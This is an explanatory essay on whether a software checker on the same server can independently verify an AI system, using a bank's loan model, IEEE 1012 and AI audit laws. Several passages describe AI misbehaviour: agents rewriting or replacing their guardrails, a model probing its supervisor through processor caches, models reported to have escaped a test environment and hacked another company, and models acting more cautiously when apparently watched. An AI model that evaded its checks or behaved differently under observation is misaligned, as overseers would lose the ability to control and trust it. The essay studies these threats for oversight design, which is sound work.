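# Can software independently verify an AI system that runs on the same hardware?

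## What shares a machine when software checks an AI system?

Many organisations that use AI to make decisions about people also run other software to check it. That software may block an answer that contains someone's bank details, test a decision against a legal rule, or keep a record for an inspector. It often runs on the same computer as the AI. Critics argue that such a check cannot be independent, because anything that goes wrong in the computer can affect both programs. Others reply that software can isolate two programs from each other even on one machine. How much the two programs share depends on where in the machine each one runs.

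A *checker* is a program or device that tests whether an AI system's computation or behaviour meets a rule. The *checked AI* is the system it tests. A *compliance tool* is a checker whose results serve as evidence that an organisation follows legal or policy rules. *Shared hardware*, which some authors call the "substrate", means the physical parts that the checker and the checked AI both use.

### A bank, its model and its compliance tool

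A bank might score loan applications with a large neural network. Many credit models are small enough to run on an ordinary processor, but this one reads payslips and account statements as well as the application form, and it returns a score with a short written reason. It runs on a server with eight GPUs (graphics processing units, chips that do many calculations in parallel). The model would count as high-risk in the European Union because Annex III of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, except those that detect fraud (text at artificialintelligenceact.eu).

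The bank's compliance tool has four parts, after a design in *Closing the Verification Gap in the EU AI Act*, a community post on the European Commission's Futurium site and not Commission policy:

- An output filter sits between the model and the loan officer and inspects each score and reason before delivery. Filters of this type can look for sensitive data, screen content and apply an organisation's own validation rules, as Red Hat's *Deploying NeMo Guardrails* explains for one open-source product.
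- A rule engine turns legal requirements into automatic decisions. It might hold any refusal that comes without a reason.
- A behaviour monitor looks for patterns over time, such as a rising refusal rate among applicants over sixty.
- An audit log records events in a form that nobody should be able to alter afterwards, and alerts the authority to a violation without disclosing the underlying data.

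According to the post, companies still demonstrate compliance mainly through self-assessment and paper files, and regulators have no independent technical means of testing those claims. The design is a proposal, and the author wants engineers, security specialists and lawyers to review it before anyone deploys it.

Of the four parts, the log has the clearest legal basis. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor the systems in use. For credit scoring, this requirement starts on 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* reports that current logs typically hold inputs, outputs, timestamps, model versions and errors, and argues that these records miss failures in how people and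 AI divide the work.

The filter and the rule engine can stop a decision because they act before it leaves the bank, while the monitor and the log deal with what has already happened. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), a paper on controlling AI systems that act through other software, explains that a tool that reads logs afterwards can detect a breach but cannot satisfy a legal duty to prevent one. Such a tool is still the only option for a company that rents an AI service and does not control the environment where it runs.

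### The parts of the server

The bank might buy a machine like the DGX B200, an eight-GPU server from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Its main processors are two Intel chips, each with 56 cores, the circuits that carry out a program's instructions. The operating system can switch programs on and off a core many times a second, so two programs may take turns on the same circuits.

Cache is a small, fast memory on the same chip as the cores that holds copies of recently used data. Each core normally has some cache to itself and shares a larger one with its neighbours. One program can therefore push another's data out of the shared cache, and slow the other program down, even without permission to read that data.

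Main memory holds the programs running on the processor and their data. The DGX B200 has 2 TB of it, on 32 modules. Its eight GPUs, which do the model's arithmetic, have another 1,440 GB in total.

The server comes with Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system. An operating system assigns processor cores and memory to each program, and the processor enforces those limits. To do this, the operating system's innermost part, the kernel, ordinarily has access to the memory of every program it manages. Cloud companies often add a hypervisor, a layer of software that divides one server into several virtual machines. Each virtual machine has its own operating system and behaves much like a separate computer. Firmware operates at a still lower level. It is code stored in the components themselves that starts the machine before any operating system loads and keeps controlling parts such as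 the network cards afterward.

A filter and a model on the same server also share its power supplies. The DGX B200 has six and needs at least three to start. With fewer, only the management controller remains available. Administrators use this small computer on the board to reach the server remotely. A filter on the main processor would go down with the model. The newer DGX B300 has twelve supplies and the same minimum of three, according to the user guide from NVIDIA (2025). The additional supplies make an outage less likely, but they feed the whole server, so the filter and the model still depend on the same ones.

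### One server, several memories

A GPU server has both main memory and GPU memory, which complicates critics' frequent objection that a checker on the same hardware shares memory with the AI system. A loan application arrives through a network card and lands in main memory. The bank's serving program, which runs on the main processor, copies it into GPU memory and starts the calculation on the GPU. The GPU computes the score, the serving program copies it back into main memory, and the filter reads it there.

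NVIDIA's *Programming Model* describes a main processor and GPUs that each have their own attached memory chips. Every GPU program starts on the main processor. When a program explicitly reserves memory on one type of device, normally only code running on that device can use it. A faulty memory chip on a GPU can therefore corrupt the model's numbers without affecting the filter's code. But the application and the finished score both pass through the main processor's memory, so a fault there can affect both the model and the filter. If it changes an applicant's income before either program has read it, the model scores the wrong figure and the filter checks the score against the same wrong figure.

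Filters commonly run on the main processor. NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's open-source filtering framework, includes a detector for prompts that try to get a model to break its rules, and the code in NVIDIA's documentation runs that detector on the main processor by default. *Developing LLM guardrail configs locally with NeMo Guardrails* (Geada, 2026) shows developers how to build and test filter settings on their own machines without a GPU or a language model. A production filter may need more computing power than that. If the bank's monitor were a large neural network, the bank would probably want to run it on a GPU. Two programs on one GPU use the same memory chips and normally the same second-level cache, which serves all of the GPU's computing units.

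Unified memory is an exception to the rule that each chip keeps to its own memory. It lets code on the main processor and code on a GPU use the same data, and the system moves the data to whichever chip needs it. Most Linux systems support this fully, according to NVIDIA's *Unified and System Memory*. On machines such as Grace Blackwell, which join an NVIDIA processor to the GPU by a fast link, the processor can read some data in GPU memory without moving it. But the shared memory addresses exist only within a single *process*, meaning one running program with its own area of memory, so unified memory alone does not give a filter in a different process access to the model's data.

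### Four places to put the checker

The AI Act prescribes no technical architecture for oversight, as another Futurium post, *Article 14 at runtime*, points out, so the bank can choose where its checker runs. Open Policy Agent's *Integrating OPA*, the manual for an open-source rule engine, recommends running the engine on the same host as the application so that decisions are fast and the engine is available when the application needs it. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, give a related reason for keeping the checker close. They divide compliance software into an "Inspector", which diagnoses breaches, and a "Mechanic", which repairs the AI system and then has the Inspector test it again. They argue that the Inspector needs current information because data even a fraction of a second old raises the risk of a wrong finding.

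The checking software is closest to the AI when it runs inside the AI's own process. Open Policy Agent offers a package for embedding its rule engine in another program. The rules then share memory with the bank's serving program, so a bug in either one can overwrite the other's memory or crash both.

A checker can instead run as another process on the same operating system. The detector in NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Detection Deployment* runs as its own server, and other programs send it requests. NVIDIA's *Using Docker* adds slightly more isolation by putting a fact-checking service in a separate container, which is a process or group of processes with a restricted view of the machine's files and network. The example settings give the service's address as "localhost", the name a program uses for the computer it is running on. A container still depends on the same kernel as the other programs on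 the machine.

A checker that runs in a separate virtual machine from the model also has its own operating system, so its kernel keeps running if the model's kernel crashes. Both still depend on the hypervisor, and they may take turns on the same processor cores unless an administrator reserves cores for each.

The last placement is another device, most simply a second server. The table sets out the usual arrangement for each placement.

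| Part | Same process | Another process | Another virtual machine | Second server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program's own area of memory | shared | separate | separate | separate |
| Operating system | shared | shared | separate | separate |
| Hypervisor, if present | shared | shared | shared | separate |
| Processor cores | shared | usually shared | shared unless reserved | separate |
| Larger processor cache | shared | usually shared | usually shared | separate |
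| Main memory chips | shared | shared | shared | separate |
| GPU and its memory | shared if the checker uses that GPU | shared if the checker uses that GPU | shared if both have access to that GPU | separate |
| Firmware | shared | shared | shared | own copy |
| Power supplies | shared | shared | shared | separate |

Running the checker in a separate process or virtual machine is *logical separation*. Software and processor permissions keep the two programs apart, but they use the same physical parts. Running the checker on different parts is *physical separation*, which comes in degrees. If the bank moves its filter to a spare GPU, the filter gets its own arithmetic circuits and GPU memory, but its program still starts on the main processor under the same operating system. The DGX B200 also has two BlueField network cards with their own processor cores and memory. A checker running there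 would not share the main processor or its memory, but it would still share the server's power supplies. Even two servers in one building may share an electricity feed and run the same firmware version.

### Confirming a computation, judging behaviour

A checker may confirm that a computation took place as declared, or it may judge whether the AI's behaviour is acceptable. For a loan model, the first job means confirming that the approved version processed this application and produced this score. The second might mean checking whether the model treats applicants from one district unfairly. Passing one check does not guarantee passing the other, because a server can run a biased model correctly, or garble a calculation and still return a score that breaks no rule and gets through the bank's filter.

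The filter, the rule engine and the monitor mostly judge behaviour. The log can help verify both behaviour and facts about the system itself, provided it includes the model's version. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief on checking the most advanced systems, lists examples of both that are verifiable now or soon. They include the amount of computing power a developer uses, the origin of training data and compliance with safety evaluations. The brief treats software and hardware mechanisms as separate ways to verify them.

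Someone can confirm a computation fairly definitively by running the same model on the same input and comparing the results. But GPUs add long lists of rounded numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions can change the last digits of the total. Two runs on different chips may therefore not match exactly, even if nobody tampered with either. Judging behaviour is harder because there is no reference answer to compare against, so the bank must first decide what counts as unfair and then collect enough cases to see it. *Assessing High-Risk Systems* (2025), a framework for checks under the AI Act, treats the data, the model, the organisation's processes and the final product as separate targets. A regulator learns little from a good result for the model alone if the bank later puts a different version into service, and finding that out means confirming the computation.

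### Accidental faults and deliberate interference

A checker can be misled by accidental faults or by interference. Accidental faults include a flipped bit in memory, a software bug or a failing power supply. Interference is deliberate, or at least directed, and happens when the operator, an intruder or the AI itself changes the checker's inputs or behavior. Marino and Lane make a similar distinction when they warn that information from untrusted suppliers may be wrong through error or attack. Protection against accidental faults may not help with interference, or the reverse. Error-correcting memory can repair a flipped bit, but it can't stop an administrator from deleting entries from the audit log.

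How much the AI could interfere depends on what it can do. A loan model that returns only a score and a paragraph of text has few ways to reach the filter's settings, while an AI agent that can run commands on the server has many more. The loan model's text could still be worded to get past the filter. The controls in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* intercept each action before it happens. They depend on the agent staying inside the environment where its actions can be intercepted, which the paper calls "an architectural assumption, not a proven invariant."

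The bank, as operator, has the most access. Its administrators can normally replace the filter, change the rules or stop the log. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* gives this privileged access as one reason for trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a chip that isolate a program from the rest of the machine and can report which software is running. The bank's own engineers may not worry about this access, because they want to catch bugs and have no reason to deceive themselves. But a regulator who receives the same log has to consider that the bank could have edited it.

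## Why do critics say a checker on the same hardware cannot be independent?

A regulator who suspects the bank of editing its log distrusts the bank. Some critics distrust the server as well. As long as the filter runs on the machine that runs the loan model, they argue, its approval cannot count as independent evidence. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Independent verification requires a checker that does not fail or give way when the checked AI does.
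2. A checker on the same hardware shares memory, cache and ways of failing with the checked AI.
3. Anything the two share can fail for both, and anyone who alters it alters it for both.
4. Therefore, a checker on the same hardware does not provide independent verification.

"Fail or give way" covers accidental faults and interference by the AI or by people, so the argument has three versions. The reliability version is about accidental faults. The security version is about an AI that can interfere with its checker. The authority version is about people who judge their own case, such as a manager who wants more loans approved and tells an engineer to turn the filter off.

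Critics often mix different versions of this objection. ArkForge's *The Compliance Officer's Blind Spot*, a vendor's blog post, calls ordinary logs "claims, not evidence", partly because the infrastructure that runs the AI also writes the logs and partly because the team that runs the AI can modify them. Using a second server would address the infrastructure problem but not the team's ability to modify the logs.

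### Accidental faults

BRIK64, a company that is planning a checking chip, makes the reliability version of the argument in its post *A $10 Chip That Makes AI Harm Impossible* (2026). It admits that its own software guardrails "run on the same CPU as the AI they are protecting", and compares them to a fire alarm inside a furnace, which melts in the heat it should report. Its remedy is a separate chip, at $5 to $10 each in volume, that would allow or block every action the AI proposes. The company expects the first one in 2028 and forecasts that the EU and the US will require it for high-risk systems between 2030 and 2035.

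A company with that plan stands to gain if people believe that software will never be enough, and the post includes no measurements of how often one fault disables both programs. The furnace example also applies only loosely to a GPU server, because most of a large model's arithmetic there does not run on the CPU.

Some critics who make this case do not sell chips. *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025), a short research abstract from the University of Cambridge, describes ongoing work on physical limits to a robot's speed, force and reach. The limits would hold whatever state the robot's software was in, much as a circuit breaker responds only to current. Young offers them as a complement to software safety. They would cap the damage from a wrong decision but would not show whether the decision was right. The case for a physical backstop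 is therefore much more modest than the claim that software on the same machine cannot verify anything.

### An AI that can reach its checker

In the security version of this argument, the AI being checked is a potential opponent. Grassby (2026) argues in *Governing Intelligence at the Hardware Layer* that any security mechanism on the same layer as a threat is ultimately vulnerable to it. Malware can disable antivirus software that runs in the same operating system. He writes that engineers have responded to problems like this by moving the protection into isolated hardware, such as modules that guard cryptographic keys. He wants the same for AI, using a "governance chip" with its own keys, clock and power management.

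Grassby is an interested party too. He has filed patent specifications for the chip through his company, Phatfella Limited. According to *Governing Intelligence at the Hardware Layer* (2026), a summary from AIEP, the programme behind the chip, the licensing scheme is commercially enforceable only because hardware would generate the compliance certificates. The chip does not exist yet, and AIEP demonstrates its protocol with a software emulator. Many of the claims Grassby labels "demonstrated" rest on his own specifications, which describe what the chip should do but do not test whether it does.

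His history also supports a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. One of his examples of physical isolation is the trusted execution environment, which usually runs on the same processor as the software it keeps out. If that counts as enough separation, sharing a chip cannot by itself rule out independence.

Grassby does consider software governance largely adequate for narrow AI, and he gives credit scoring models like the bank's as an example. Such a model cannot reason about its own constraints or work out which program is monitoring it. The remaining risks are bugs, hostile inputs from outsiders, and administrators who tamper with logs. He expects software checks to become gradually less adequate as AI systems learn to model their own operation, so his argument mainly concerns systems far more capable than a loan scorer.

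Michael Vallas of the security company Goldilock Secure describes software controls as code meant to protect other code. He argues for hardware that can physically disconnect parts of a network on demand. He cites the NotPetya and SolarWinds attacks, in which intruders obtained valid credentials and then rewrote or disabled the access controls. Those attacks show how much an intruder can do with the right permissions, but they moved through networks of many separate machines, so they provide little evidence about the danger of sharing a processor.

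*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025), a proposal for containing dangerous AI models, points out that caches and other parts of a processor can hold traces of both a supervising program and the program it supervises. A hostile model could use those traces to learn about its supervisor, so the paper proposes separate cores and memory for the two.

### People who judge their own case

The authority version of the objection is older than computers. *AI cannot audit itself, and the profession knows why*, published in Accounting Today, says the modern standardised audit opinion developed after the crash of 1929, when companies' certification of their own accounts had failed catastrophically. Fortune (2026) made a similar complaint about AI companies after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. The article argued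 that the public knew about such incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them, and that no independent institution would have discovered them. It also reported that Hugging Face's security team had noticed suspicious activity, so outsiders could see some sign of the incident. But Hugging Face noticed it as the victim, and had no general duty to inspect OpenAI's systems.

*The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance* (Sawaf, 2026) gives the fullest philosophical treatment of this objection. It is a preprint that was under peer review at the journal *AI and Ethics* in May 2026. Sawaf, at the University of Edinburgh, objects that AI companies' internal oversight runs on the same "compute substrate" as the model and under the authority of the organisation that profits from it. He compares this to a football team refereeing its own match, and cites the legal maxim *nemo iudex in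 causa sua*, that nobody should be a judge in their own cause. He says that courts, financial audits, bank supervision, drug approval and professional licensing all came to require an outside judge.

Sawaf's complaint combines a point about computers with a point about organisations, but his precedents support only the second. Someone who audits a company's accounts is an outsider if they don't work for the company, regardless of whose computer they use.

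In one of Sawaf's thought experiments, an AI system evaluates its own outputs flawlessly and catches every harmful response. He denies that this would be governance, because nobody outside could confirm the system's account of itself, just as nobody would accept a brilliant audit as independent if the auditor were on the firm's payroll. A flawless evaluator has no faults to share, so his objection here cannot be about shared faults and must be about who does the judging.

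Sawaf also argues that self-evaluation is unreliable, because "the evaluator and the evaluated share a substrate" and will drift together. But in his example, an AI system judges its own behaviour by its own principles, so the shared substrate is the model itself. A copy of the model on another server would have the same bias, while a simple rule engine on the original server would not. Sawaf accepts that self-evaluation can be reliable when the evaluator is trivially independent, like a thermostat measuring a room, or when its failures are independent of the system's.

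His proposed architecture fits this reading. It places a "judgment layer" between the AI system and its users, which receives each prompt before the AI does and each output before anyone else does. Someone other than the AI's operator must produce, host and maintain the layer. It must also be accountable to another body, work at the AI's speed, and leave its decisions open to inspection. Sawaf doesn't specify a separate chip. A public authority could run the layer in a virtual machine rented from a cloud company, while the bank ran its model in another virtual machine on the same physical server. That would satisfy his demands about who is in charge, whereas running the layer on a second server that the bank bought and administered itself would not. His conclusion repeats that judgment and reasoning cannot share a substrate, which would rule out the cloud arrangement if "substrate" means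 chips, but his argument about authority doesn't require that meaning.

Sawaf agrees that an outside judge would need to see a company's model at work, but he rejects the obvious objection that only the company can. He leaves the technical design to a later paper and has not tested the proposal. He also excludes AI that runs locally or in isolation, which could include a loan model that the bank keeps off public networks. His conclusion is about legitimacy, and he calls companies' safety engineering valuable and wants it to continue. A reader can accept his whole argument about authority and still think that a filter on shared hardware gives the bank's own engineers accurate information.

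### Does the conclusion follow?

The second premise is too broad for a GPU server, where the filter and most of the model's calculations may use different memory chips. But suppose all three premises are true. Premise 1 requires that the checker does not fail when the AI does, while premise 3 is only about what *can* happen to a shared part. The possibility of a joint failure does not violate that requirement unless one also assumes that any sharing at all defeats independence.

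An invented example shows how much this addition assumes. Say the loan model makes 1,000 errors in a year. One comes from a memory fault that also causes the filter to miss the error, and the other 999 come from misleading patterns in the training data. Whether the filter catches those 999 depends on its rules, not on the shared memory.

The added premise, that sharing anything prevents independence, would also rule out arrangements that the critics themselves recommend. Two servers may use the same electricity supply, two chips may come from the same manufacturer, and two computers may belong to the same company. The premise would rule out every other independent checker too, because a checker has to receive something from the AI in order to check it. Sawaf's judgment layer handles every message that goes in or out of the system, and he insists that separation does not mean isolation.

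### Which sharing matters?

Critics could use a better premise, which is close to Sawaf's remark about independent failures. A check for a particular failure is not independent if something the checker shares with the AI could plausibly both cause that failure and keep the checker from reporting it.

This version no longer condemns every shared part. If two servers on one electricity supply lose power, both stop. The filter approves nothing, but the model produces nothing for it to approve, so no bad decision leaves the bank. Other cases come out differently:

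| Failure the bank wants to catch | Shared thing that could cause it and hide it | Would a second server help? |
|---|---|---|
| A memory fault changes an applicant's income before either program reads it | Main memory | Yes, if the server gets its own copy of the application |
| An AI agent rewrites the filter's rules | Operating system | Yes, unless the agent can log in there too |
| Staff delete refusals from the log | The bank's administrators | No, if the same people run it |
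| The model underrates one district because of its training data | None of the hardware | No |

A shared part can matter to one user and not to another. A bank looking for unfair refusals has little reason to care that one company made all its chips. But it matters to two parties who each suspect that the other's chips contain a hidden way to falsify results. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system for such parties, which controls the movement of information so that they do not need chips they both trust.

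CNCF's *AI sandboxing is having its Kubernetes moment* (2026) advises operators who run many programs on one machine to give each workload its own operating-system kernel, because the shared kernel is the single point of failure. Virtual machines can provide separate kernels on a single server. Mickens and his co-authors, who are trying to contain a model that might study its supervisor for weaknesses, also want separate cores and memory.

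The narrower premise is much easier to defend than the claim that any sharing rules out independence, but it means that running on the same hardware is no longer enough to show that a checker cannot be independent. A critic has to name the failure and the shared part, and give some reason to think that the part would produce the failure and hide it often enough to matter. This takes evidence about how hardware fails if the concern is accidental faults, or about how well software isolates programs from each other if the concern is interference.

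### Is a separate process enough?

Dobrin and Chmiel (2026), in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, agree with the hardware critics about the problem and locate the boundary somewhere else. An AI agent can reach any control that sits inside its own process, they argue, because anything that influences the agent can influence the control. An agent that can run code might simply replace a guardrail function with one that approves everything. Their answer is to run the control in a separate operating-system process, which can be on the same machine. (Their "kernel" is this control program, and has nothing to do with the kernel of the operating system.)

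ARYA Labs (2026), the company affiliated with the paper, claims in a press release that the agent cannot disable this process even at full autonomy. The paper makes the more cautious claim that a separate process is necessary but not sufficient, and it adds three requirements. Every consequential action must pass through the control, with no other route available. If the control is unreachable, the action must not happen. Outsiders must be able to verify a signed record of what the control allowed. None of the four requirements calls for a separate chip.

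Dobrin and Chmiel tested their program against an AI built to escape it. The AI attempted 1,000 changes to its own system, and the program blocked all 704 that targeted safety-critical parts. This is encouraging, but Dobrin and Chmiel co-founded the company that makes the program, designed the attacks themselves, and have not yet commissioned an outside team to test it.

The main difficulty is that the paper assumes the host machine is trustworthy, with ordinary access controls, monitoring and security updates. Hardware critics reject this assumption. A separate process still depends on the same operating system as the AI, so an agent that took over the operating system could reach the control through it. The critics can point to the Hugging Face incident, in which, Fortune reported, OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown software vulnerability. No operator can install an update for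 a flaw that nobody has found. Dobrin and Chmiel can reply that an undiscovered flaw is a risk for any design, and that a bank can judge how large the risk is for the AI it runs. The risk is small for a loan model that cannot run commands.

Running the checker in a separate process or on a separate chip does not settle the objection about who has authority over it. The paper acknowledges that an operator who signs a malicious policy can still get it enforced, although outsiders who hold the operator's public key could detect the misuse afterwards. It describes a plan to require approval from several parties, which would change who holds the keys and could be done without changing the hardware.

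## What does “independent” mean in verification?

People describe two different changes as making a checker more independent. One is to require several parties to approve its rules, as Dobrin and Chmiel plan, which would make it harder for one bank manager to weaken them. The other is to add a second server, which would help if a memory chip were faulty. Each change addresses only one of these problems, so two people can agree on every fact about a checker and still disagree about whether it is independent.

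### Independence of people and budgets

The most detailed engineering definition comes from IEEE 1012, a standard for verification and validation published by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. Verification and validation mean finding out whether software meets its requirements and whether it does what its users need. The 2004 edition, from IEEE (2005), defines independence by three parameters:

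- *Technical independence* means that the people who verify the software did not help to develop it. They form their own understanding of the problem, because a fresh viewpoint can catch subtle errors that the developers are too close to see.
- *Managerial independence* means that a separate organisation does the verifying. It chooses what to test, how and when, and it reports its findings without needing the developers' approval.
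- *Financial independence* means that an organisation other than the developer controls the budget, so nobody can stop an awkward test by diverting the money.

Other bodies use almost the same list. NASA's handbook on software assurance lists technical, managerial and cost independence. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, call independence the "most misunderstood" feature of this kind of verification. The IEEE definition is in an annex that offers guidance but imposes no requirements. The annex kept that status in IEEE (2012). The current edition, IEEE (2025), covers systems and hardware as well as software.

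The 2004 annex grades each kind of independence as rigorous, conditional or minimal. An outside organisation with its own staff and budget is graded rigorous on all three kinds. If it works alongside the developers to give them quick feedback, its technical independence drops to conditional. A developer that verifies its own product with different staff is graded conditional on all three, and this is the highest grade the bank's compliance team could get. According to IEEE, regulations and standards generally require rigorous independence for software whose failure could kill people or cause significant social or financial loss.

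### What the standard allows people to share

The annex discusses the verifier's tools but not whose computer the verifier uses. Verifiers should have their own programs for testing and analysis, but they may share some tools with the developers, including compilers (programs that translate written code into a processor's instructions), other utilities, and simulations that would cost too much to build twice. They must run qualification tests on the shared tools to make sure these contain no errors that could hide errors in the software under test. Off-the-shelf tools with a long history of use are exempt. According to the annex, checking the input data matters most for those tools.

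A shared server is a bit like a shared compiler, since both programs depend on it and a second one costs money. By analogy, the bank could let its filter share the model's server if it tested the server for faults that might both cause a wrong score and keep the filter from catching it. The exemption for long use applies less well to servers, because thousands of satisfied customers are good evidence that a server's design works but can't show that a particular memory module in the bank's machine is still sound. The advice about inputs applies directly, since the filter and the model may both read the same corrupted income figure.

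This is only an analogy, because IEEE 1012 is about people who test software as others develop it, whereas the bank's filter is a program that inspects every loan decision. Still, instead of banning shared tools, the annex makes their use depend on whether they could hide the errors that the verifier is looking for.

### Statistical independence

Two teams can be separate in all three of IEEE's senses and still make the same mistake. In its advice on reused software, IEEE describes building a second version of a function and comparing its results with the original's. It warns that an error in the second version can mask a similar error in the original. It adds that the chance of two independent sources producing similar errors "should be small or unlikely", but offers no measurement to support this.

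Statistics has a precise definition. Two events A and B are independent when

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B),

which means that learning whether one happened tells you nothing about the other. For the bank, let A be "the model gives this application a wrong score" and B be "the filter is blind on this application", meaning that it would approve any score at all.

Suppose that out of 10,000 applications, the model gets 200 wrong (2%) and the filter would miss an error on 500 (5%). If the two events are independent, both happen on 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1% of applications, so about 10 wrong scores get through. But perhaps both programs are less reliable for self-employed applicants, whose income is irregular, and 100 of the model's 200 errors are among the 500 applications where the filter would miss them. Then 100 wrong scores get through, ten times as many, although neither program's failure rate has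 changed.

The overlap could also be zero, if the filter failed only where the model was reliable. The two events would then be statistically *dependent*, even though this is the best case for the bank. A bank wants as little overlap as possible from a checker, and statistical independence is just a convenient benchmark for that.

The same arithmetic shows that shared hardware matters more as the checker improves. If a memory fault corrupts the score and also stops the filter from catching the error on one application in 10,000 (an invented rate, and surely too high), the number of wrong scores that get through rises from about 10 to about 11 per 10,000, which the bank would hardly notice. If the bank then improves its filter until, memory faults aside, it would miss a wrong score on only 5 applications in 10,000, the wrong scores that get through by chance fall to 0.1 per 10,000 applications,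 while the memory fault still contributes 1. The fault then accounts for roughly ten of every eleven errors that get through.

### Independence from interference

Failure rates describe accidental failures, so they are a poor guide to what an opponent can do, since an opponent can look for the 5 blind spots and use them every time. A checker is independent from interference by a particular party if that party cannot change what the checker reads, the rules it applies, how it runs or what it reports.

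Anyone who calls verification independent has to name what it is independent of. The National Academies describe independence as a verification team's freedom "to operate without interference or restraint", where the interference would likely come from a manager. Industrial safety standards apply a similar idea to pieces of software that share a controller. With AI, the system being checked might itself interfere with the verification.

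An AI system can distort a check without interfering with the checker. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, Scientific American, September 2026) describes tests by the nonprofit lab Transluce that kept the tasks the same but varied who the model appeared to be talking to. Models gave more cautious answers when that person appeared to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, and a loan model that receives only application forms has little chance to distinguish a test from a real customer. But where the problem exists, moving the test to another computer does not fix it, because the model is responding to the content of its input.

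### Two checkers for one loan model

The bank's compliance team could buy a second server and run its own filter there. Or an outside auditor could write a filter and install it on the bank's original server, next to the model.

| Kind of independence | Bank's filter on a second server | Auditor's filter on the bank's server |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | conditional, if the filter's authors did not build the model | yes |
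| Managerial | no | yes, if the auditor chooses the tests and reports freely |
| Financial | no | partial, because the bank pays the fee |
| Statistical, for a fault in the server's memory | yes, if the second server gets its own copy of the application | no |
| Statistical, for a misreading of the lending rules | doubtful, since colleagues may share the misreading | more likely |
| From interference by the AI | yes, unless the AI can log in to the second server | depends on how well software isolates the filter |
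| From interference by the bank's administrators | no | no, without extra protection |

In the last row, the auditor has its own staff, methods and reporting line, yet a bank administrator can still replace its filter because the administrator controls the machine. The filter would be just as exposed on a second server in the bank's basement under the same administrator, so sharing a server with the model isn't the cause. This is one reason for Sawaf's demand that someone other than the AI's operator both write and host the judgment layer.

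So which filter counts as independent depends on the failure you are worried about. An engineer at the bank who has seen memory errors corrupt scores should prefer the second server, while a regulator who suspects the bank of hiding unfair refusals should prefer the auditor. The regulator should also ask what stops the bank from tampering with the auditor's filter.

### What AI laws ask for

AI laws mostly regulate who the verifier is and who pays, rather than where the checker runs. This suggests that legislators did not have the hardware critics' concern in mind.

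The EU AI Act's main provision on independent verifiers is Article 31, which covers notified bodies, the organisations that member states designate to assess products before they go on sale. A notified body must be "independent of the provider" of the AI system it assesses, and neither it nor its assessors may take part in the system's design or marketing. But under Article 43, providers of credit-scoring systems assess their own compliance by internal control, so a bank that builds its own model is its own assessor and might never deal with a notified body.

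The Act's technical articles do not require a separate machine either. Under Articles 19 and 26, the system's provider and the organisation that uses it keep the event logs required by Article 12. Article 14 requires that "natural persons" can oversee the system effectively. Article 15, on accuracy and robustness, comes closest to addressing hardware by allowing robustness to be "achieved through technical redundancy solutions", such as backups or fail-safe plans. A spare server could be one of these, but redundancy is optional, and its purpose is to keep the AI system working through errors and faults, not to check the system's output.

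Illinois went further on outside verification in July 2026, when it enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The law covers companies that develop advanced AI models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. From 2028, these companies must hire "a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" every year (quoted in DLA Piper, 2026). The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls and have technical expertise (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

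CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that John Curran, the Republican leader in the state senate, complained in committee that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from doing the audits. Amendments then clarified who may act as an auditor, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists Curran among the bill's later co-sponsors. The law requires auditors to have technical expertise and restricts their financial ties. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer beyond its fee, and the fee cannot depend on the result. Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the developer also may not own a stake in its auditor.

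Auditors must work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", so a future standard could still introduce a rule about where test software should run. The auditor's report must also describe its methods and the information it reviewed, and an auditor could disclose there that it ran its tests on the developer's own machines.

California followed on 9 September 2026 with two laws. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, as CIO Dive reports. According to the legislative summary on CalMatters, an auditor may not negotiate for a job with the company during the audit, or accept an audit if a "financial, business, employment, or other interest or relationship" would be expected to impair its objectivity. SB 813 creates a special class of auditor, the *independent verification organisation*, and gives a state agency until the start of 2028 to write the criteria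 for it.

The best candidate for an exception is the text of SB 813, published in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The agency must consider whether the organisation has "no operational or management dependence on the party being assessed". This could be read to cover an auditor whose tests run only on a server that the developer owns and administers, but the rest of the clause suggests otherwise. It concerns freedom from the company's control "in reaching conclusions or making recommendations", and the safeguards it mentions are contracts and conflict-of-interest policies.

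Even the broad reading would not prohibit shared hardware. If an auditor and a developer rented virtual machines on the same cloud server, the auditor would depend on the cloud company, not on the developer. The broad reading would prohibit the auditor's filter on the bank's server because the bank runs that server. The agency has not yet written the criteria, so it is unclear how it will read the phrase.

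These laws do not clearly require a bank to buy a second server for its checker, and buying one would not make the bank's compliance team an independent auditor in Illinois or California.

### Are paid auditors independent?

These laws let the company under audit pay the auditor, and critics think this ruins the independence the laws are meant to secure. In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl compares AI auditors to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 crash. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans. If an analyst refused to give a package the top rating, the bank could take it to a more compliant agency. The government certified the agencies, but the penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened their survival, while a strict agency would have lost customers at once.

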